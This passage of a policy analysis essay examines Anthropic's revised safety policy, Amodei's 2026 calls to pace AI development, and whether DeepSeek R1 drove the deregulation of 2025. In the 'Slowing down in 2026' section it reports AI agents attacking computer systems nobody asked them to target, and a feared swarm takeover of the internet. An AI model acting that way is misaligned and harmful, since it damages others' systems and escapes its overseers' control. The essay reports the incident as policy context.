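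These rules answer some objections to marginal-risk arguments, because a company that must publish its comparison cannot quietly assume that its rivals are worse. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. In late April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review.

The critics' best argument, made by Williams and Freund, is that a company that pauses work at great expense sends a credible signal that it thinks the danger is serious, and might push governments and rivals to act. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company carried on. In its collective-action argument, Anthropic treats the behaviour of other developers as fixed, but a public pause would be partly meant to change it. Williams and Freund had doubted, though, that Anthropic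 would ever pause, so they thought less had been lost than some other critics did.

They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They argued that if only binding rules can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for them. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

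Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safety and could lower it if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts with a lower level and will raise it if rivals are careful or far behind. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards if every lab is careful, but when nobody can tell how careful the others are, the new policy favours less safety than the old one did.

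### Slowing down in 2026

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

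He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every lab, coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting outside evaluators.

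On 12 September, Murphy reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development (2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Trump rejected the idea two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Altman and Musk's support was a marked change from January 2025, when Altman responded to R1 by promising to bring releases forward.

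In November, Anthropic went further on its own and delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had forced the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones.

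The promises in the competitor appendix required none of this. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close. It delayed the training run voluntarily, as the April clarification allowed.

The six-week delay probably slowed AI very little. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits.

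Waiting before using a new model for research works better, because it slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up while AI is automating its own development, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would cause delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

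The delay could still be worthwhile despite its small effect on the pace of AI, since Anthropic's main purpose was to improve one model's security and alignment. It is harder to say whether the company gave up much. One reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The public cannot determine this, though evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to.

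### How the advocates of slowing down treat China

Amodei still refuses to stop altogether, and China is one of his reasons. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote in November. He wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills on chips and related controls, and believes America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He had already linked export controls to safety in his ChinaTalk interview.

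He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but he also estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The US could slow down until its lead was gone and still not gain the time he wants. To gain it, the US would need China to slow down as well, or controls strict enough to lengthen the lead.

Lifland draws a more radical conclusion from the same problem. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

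Opponents see the same short lead as a reason not to slow down at all. The title of Leavy's (2026) opinion piece, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up their objection, which is close to the one Sacks made after R1. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted both countries to slow down, but that neither Trump nor Xi Jinping seemed interested. The two governments did agree that month on a more modest step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed.

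Anthropic became more cautious in 2026 as Amodei came to think the next models might be more dangerous. The size of China's lag cannot explain the change, because by two measures Chinese developers were about as close as they had been when R1 came out. In January 2025, Amodei had put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind, and his estimate for Chinese models in November 2026 was six to twelve months. On Raschka's index, the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind in early December, so a six-week delay equaled almost half of that lead.

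## Whether R1 caused the deregulatory turn around the Paris summit

Governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell. The American vice-president told them to worry less about safety, and European leaders promised simpler rules. Over the rest of the year, officials in Washington, London and Brussels dropped, renamed or tried to postpone several measures connected with AI safety. R1 was released shortly before these events, so it is an obvious possible cause.

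R1 caused a deregulatory step if officials would probably not have taken it otherwise. It helped if officials already wanted to act and R1 gave them a better argument or changed what they did. The step merely came after R1 if officials had started work on it before the release, or if they gave unrelated reasons that fit the rest of the evidence. Officials don't always give their real reasons, so the date they started work is important evidence.

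### What governments had decided before 27 January

France had chosen the summit's name and themes in 2024. The earlier meetings at Bletchley and Seoul had concentrated on safety, while "action", as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains, meant getting people to use AI. The themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries, but France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, partly to attract money to its own AI industry. France could not have arranged a meeting of that size in the three weeks between R1's release and the summit.

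On the opening day, Malay Mail (2025) reported that interest in restraining AI had also faded since the first two summits. It linked the pressure for lighter European rules to Trump's repeal of American ones.

R1 played no part in that repeal. The Republican Party had promised it in its platform of July 2024, and Trump carried it out on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Counsel Stack, which publishes the text of US laws, lists the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. That order cancelled 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda on many subjects.

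Three days later, Trump signed a second order, number 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and described some existing policies as barriers to innovation. He mentioned neither DeepSeek nor China. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

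Someone in the White House may have heard of R1 by the time of the 23 January order, but the order followed directly from the Republican Party's promise and came four days before the market reaction to R1. The US had therefore made its main deregulatory decisions before R1 became a political subject.

### What Vance told the summit

On 11 February, in his first foreign address as vice-president, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and protect American workers.

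Vance mentioned safety mostly as a distraction. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, arguing that it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He also said that when a large, established company calls for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This second argument does not depend on competition from China.

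Vance's complaints about Europe were mainly about the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Neither was written to deal with the dangers of frontier models. But he also said that restricting AI development now would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations.

He came closest to discussing R1 when he spoke about authoritarian governments. He said some had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop adversaries from obtaining dangerous capabilities. He then warned his audience about "cheap tech" that such governments subsidise and export, and about deals that seemed too good to be true.

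In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Hallam (2025) put Vance's warning next to the news about DeepSeek, and the warning fits a free Chinese model. But Vance named neither DeepSeek nor China. His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which American officials had been warning Europeans about for years. If he had R1 in mind, he used it as a reason to avoid Chinese products and guard American chips, not to test American models less.

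Vance also differed from Sacks on the US lead in AI. Vance said that the US was ahead and that its open regulatory environment had helped put it there. He did not claim that American caution had let anyone catch up. His speech is therefore poor evidence that officials had learned from R1 that restraint put the US at a disadvantage, although it is good evidence that they believed it did.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris, found much of Vance's speech predictable. His *Emergency blog post* lists the attack on overregulation and the commitment to American leadership among the expected themes. He welcomed Vance's remarks on the security of AI systems. The free-market R Street Institute thought the speech more important. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European, risk-averse regulation. Both could be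 right, since a predictable speech can still change how other governments talk.

### The declaration and its critics

About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed the summit's declaration, but the US and the UK did not. The signatories promised to make AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and agreed on a few practical steps, such as a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

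The British government said it agreed with much of the text. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, it objected that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the declaration the government could disagree with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the decision not to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the US.

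The American government gave no official reasons for declining to sign the summit declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the government disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* also mentions wide speculation that the diversity language was a reason. None of these objections has much to do with R1.

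Refusing to sign did not necessarily mean opposing safety either. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted much stronger restraint, had asked countries not to sign because it thought the text vague and unambitious. Taken at face value, Britain's complaint about national security was that the declaration demanded too little.

Safety was nonetheless no longer the summit's main subject. CSIS found that it had almost disappeared from the official documents and that leaders played it down in their speeches. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented its framework at the summit. They showed new products instead. Side events still covered the risk of losing control of AI, and Bengio often spoke at them. China announced a new counterpart to the Western safety institutes, though it works somewhat differently.

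Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* lists three issues he thought needed more urgency: keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic changes it would bring. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* adds that he wanted governments to monitor AI's economic effects and make sure everyone shared in the gains. He was as concerned about Chinese competition as anyone in Paris, but that concern did not make him want less attention to risk.

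### Europe's promise of simpler rules

President Emmanuel Macron wanted Europe to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", Computer Weekly reported. He pointed to the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, which France completed within about five years of the fire by committing to a clear timetable, and wanted the same speed in approving data centres and bringing AI products to market. In a CNN interview carried by Egypt Independent, he spoke of "killing some crazy regulations" and matching the United States. But he also defended regulation at the summit, arguing that people would reject AI they could not trust.

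Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, promised to apply the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" way, according to Eunews (2025). She planned to reduce paperwork through multiple "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the act itself. She argued in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) that one set of safety rules was better for business than 27 national ones, and that safety was in companies' interest. She also promised to cut red tape, as she had before R1. An earlier address, *Speech by President von der Leyen*, includes a commitment to reduce companies' reporting duties by at least 25%. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had also argued in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness that EU rules were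 holding back technology companies.

R1 probably also raised European hopes of competing in AI. The EU AI Policy Monitor's *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0* reported that several EU officials took DeepSeek as a sign that Europe could finally compete, but it disagreed with them because the largest technology companies still had great advantages. Pajot (2025), in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, likewise saw an opening for Europe in open innovation and thought DeepSeek had cast doubt on a business model that relied only on ever more computing power.

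Von der Leyen never mentioned DeepSeek, but parts of her speech fit this view. She said leadership in AI was "still up for grabs", praised open source and wanted developers to compete on ideas instead of access to chips or money. She also announced €50 billion of public money on top of the €150 billion investors and companies had pledged. If R1 influenced her, it strengthened the case for spending and open models. It gave her no particular reason to relax safety rules, because it suggested that Europe's main handicap, a shortage of computing power, mattered less than people had supposed.

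### The reasons officials gave for later steps

On 11 February, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, in which it said it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let a court order an AI company to give technical documents to someone claiming damages. If the claimant proved the other parts of the case, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise.

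The Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). This was believable, since the directive had made no significant progress after it was proposed in 2022, as Euronews (2025) reported when the withdrawal was confirmed in July. Virkkunen added that member states would have applied it in different ways. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were poor even before the summit.

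Vance's speech can hardly have prompted a document that the Commission adopted the same day, though officials already knew what the Americans thought. The explanation does not mention R1. The withdrawal was still a loss of sorts for safety restraint, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has more reason to be careful.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, gave Parliament the same explanation ten days later in *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

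The British government's announcement of the institute's new name did not mention DeepSeek. Its remark about bias and free speech seems more like a response to the Trump administration, which had complained about both, though the government did not say so. Kyle also said the change would help the economy grow as part of the Plan for Change, the government's general programme from December 2024. He said the institute's work would not change, and it has continued to test frontier models. People who see the new name as deregulation are therefore judging mostly by the loss of the word "safety".

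The American AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025, one day after the 180-day deadline in Trump's January order. R1 cannot explain why the government wrote a plan, but it may have affected what officials put in it. They opened the plan by describing a race for global dominance and recalling America's victory in the space race, in a passage that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) names China as the rival and lists the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

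R1's influence is easiest to see in two of the plan's smaller proposals. Officials wanted America to have leading open-weight models because such models could become worldwide standards. They also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, which led to the study of DeepSeek's weak safeguards that September. The second proposal added testing, though of foreign models. The plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies, as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes, so it did not directly remove any duty from a lab.

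It is harder to judge whether R1 caused the attempts to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. He opened the order with the economic and security benefits of American leadership, and accused Biden of having tried to "paralyze this industry".

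Companies had fought state regulation before R1, most visibly over SB 1047 in California. The case for a national override of state laws, however, relied heavily on the race with China, and OpenAI had cited DeepSeek in March when it asked for relief from those laws. R1 made that case easier to believe, but the Senate still voted against the override.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. Companies would have until December 2027 to comply, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already cover. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

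Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described the EU's partial retreat from regulation that May as a response to the "global context", including the fear of lagging in the AI race. R1 was part of that context, but so were Trump, Draghi's report and years of complaints from industry. The Commission also did not propose to postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. Those are the rules it would have had most reason to delay if R1 had persuaded it that safety rules were losing Europe the race in frontier models.

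### Restrictions that followed from R1

Governments also reacted to R1 with more regulation, at least of DeepSeek itself. Italy's data protection authority acted against the DeepSeek app on 30 January, after the company told it that European law did not apply to the service. Texas banned the app from state government devices the next day. Taiwan barred it from government agencies, and on 4 February Australia banned it from all federal government systems and devices. New York State followed on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. In Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood introduced a bill to remove the app from federal devices.

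The bans on DeepSeek's app are the clearest cases of R1 causing a change in policy. Hardly anyone outside the field had used a DeepSeek product before January, so governments had little reason to ban one. Officials worried mainly that user data would go to China, where the government could demand it, and much less about what the model could do. A ban on the app also leaves the weights available, and a company that runs R1 on its own servers sends no data to DeepSeek.

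The debate on chips is harder to interpret, because American policy both tightened and loosened. The Biden administration had published worldwide limits on chip exports on 13 January, a week before R1's release. After Nvidia's shares fell, the leaders of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In April the Trump administration began to require a licence to export it, officially out of concern that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

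The administration then relaxed its position. It scrapped Biden's worldwide system in May 2025 and agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. R1 probably helped cause the April restriction, which lasted about three months. Amodei's argument that R1 made export controls more important had supporters in Congress, but it did not determine the policy.

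| Step | Date | Main reasons officials gave | R1's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179 | 23 January 2025 | Ideological bias, barriers to innovation | Merely later |
| Bans on DeepSeek's app | From 30 January 2025 | Privacy and security | Caused |
| Vance's speech | 11 February 2025 | Growth, free speech, American leadership | Helped at most |
| Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive | Announced 11 February 2025 | No agreement in sight | Merely later |
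| Renaming of the UK institute | 14 February 2025 | Focus on crime and national security | Merely later |
| Licences for H20 chips | April 2025 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Helped |
| US AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Race for global dominance | Helped with the content |
| Proposed delay to the EU AI Act | November 2025 | Technical standards not ready | Merely later |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | American leadership, burden of state rules | Helped |

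The grade for Vance's speech is the least certain. He and his staff wrote it in the weeks when Washington was talking about DeepSeek, and a draft from early January, if one exists, might be quite different. The grades for the two European steps could also change if officials' notes or emails showed that they had discussed R1 privately. The grade for the order of 23 January is more certain.

### Public opinion and the legislatures

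Americans' answers to pollsters about AI barely changed in 2025, which suggests that R1 did not persuade them that caution was too risky. In August 2024, 51% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In June 2025, five months after R1, 50% said the same. The question is about AI in general and would not detect a small change in views on frontier models, but the results rule out a large swing towards enthusiasm.

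Gallup asked about the trade-off more directly in a survey in the spring of 2025. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% preferred faster development. There is no 2024 result for the same question, so it is unknown whether R1 changed these figures. But they show that the public did not share Vance's priorities three months after Paris.

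R1 is more likely to have influenced investors and officials, who had paid attention to it, than the general public. Legislators did not lose interest in regulation. In the first ten weeks of 2025, while R1 was at its most famous, state lawmakers introduced the 781 AI bills that Lehane complained about. That count is limited evidence, however, because it includes bills on all kinds of AI, many of which never had much chance of passing. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban has a similar weakness, because senators objected to the ban for several reasons, including child protection and states' rights.

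A better test would be to count how often legislators mentioned China when they opposed a safety rule, month by month from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. A jump in February 2025 would suggest that R1 had changed the argument. A steady rise from the autumn of 2024 would point to the American election instead. Researchers would also need to separate R1's effect from that of Trump's inauguration, which fell on the day of its release, partly by looking at parliaments outside the US.

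### The safety laws of 2025 and 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025. It is milder than SB 1047, which he had vetoed exactly a year earlier, before R1's release. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

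New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order against state laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. By November 2026 the state had opened registration for developers, so the federal campaign had not stopped the act.

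Illinois went further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Before the law, companies mostly judged for themselves whether they were following their own frameworks.

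The three laws are evidence against the idea that R1 had made safety rules politically impossible. State lawmakers passed them while competition with Chinese developers was about as close as it had been in January 2025.

State legislators did choose fairly light forms of restraint. A company can publish a framework or report an incident without postponing a release, and New York's revenue threshold spares small developers. Sacks and Lehane's arguments may partly explain this choice, because legislators who feared losing a short lead would prefer such rules. But Newsom had objected to SB 1047 before anyone in California politics was talking about DeepSeek, so the preference for lighter rules predated R1. The Illinois audits could be more demanding, depending on how long they take and whether developers have to wait for the results.

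The deregulatory turn lasted longer in the White House. Trump was still rejecting a slowdown in September 2026, even after the heads of several leading labs asked for one. The states may have acted partly because the federal government would not.

Britain's position changed more visibly. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Twenty-one months earlier, Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it found the text unclear on global governance.

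Burnham, like Amodei that autumn, was responding to more capable AI, not to news about China's position. The compact was still only a proposal in December 2026. According to Business Quarter (2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. Britain was therefore asking other countries to agree on safeguards that it had not yet written into a dedicated law.
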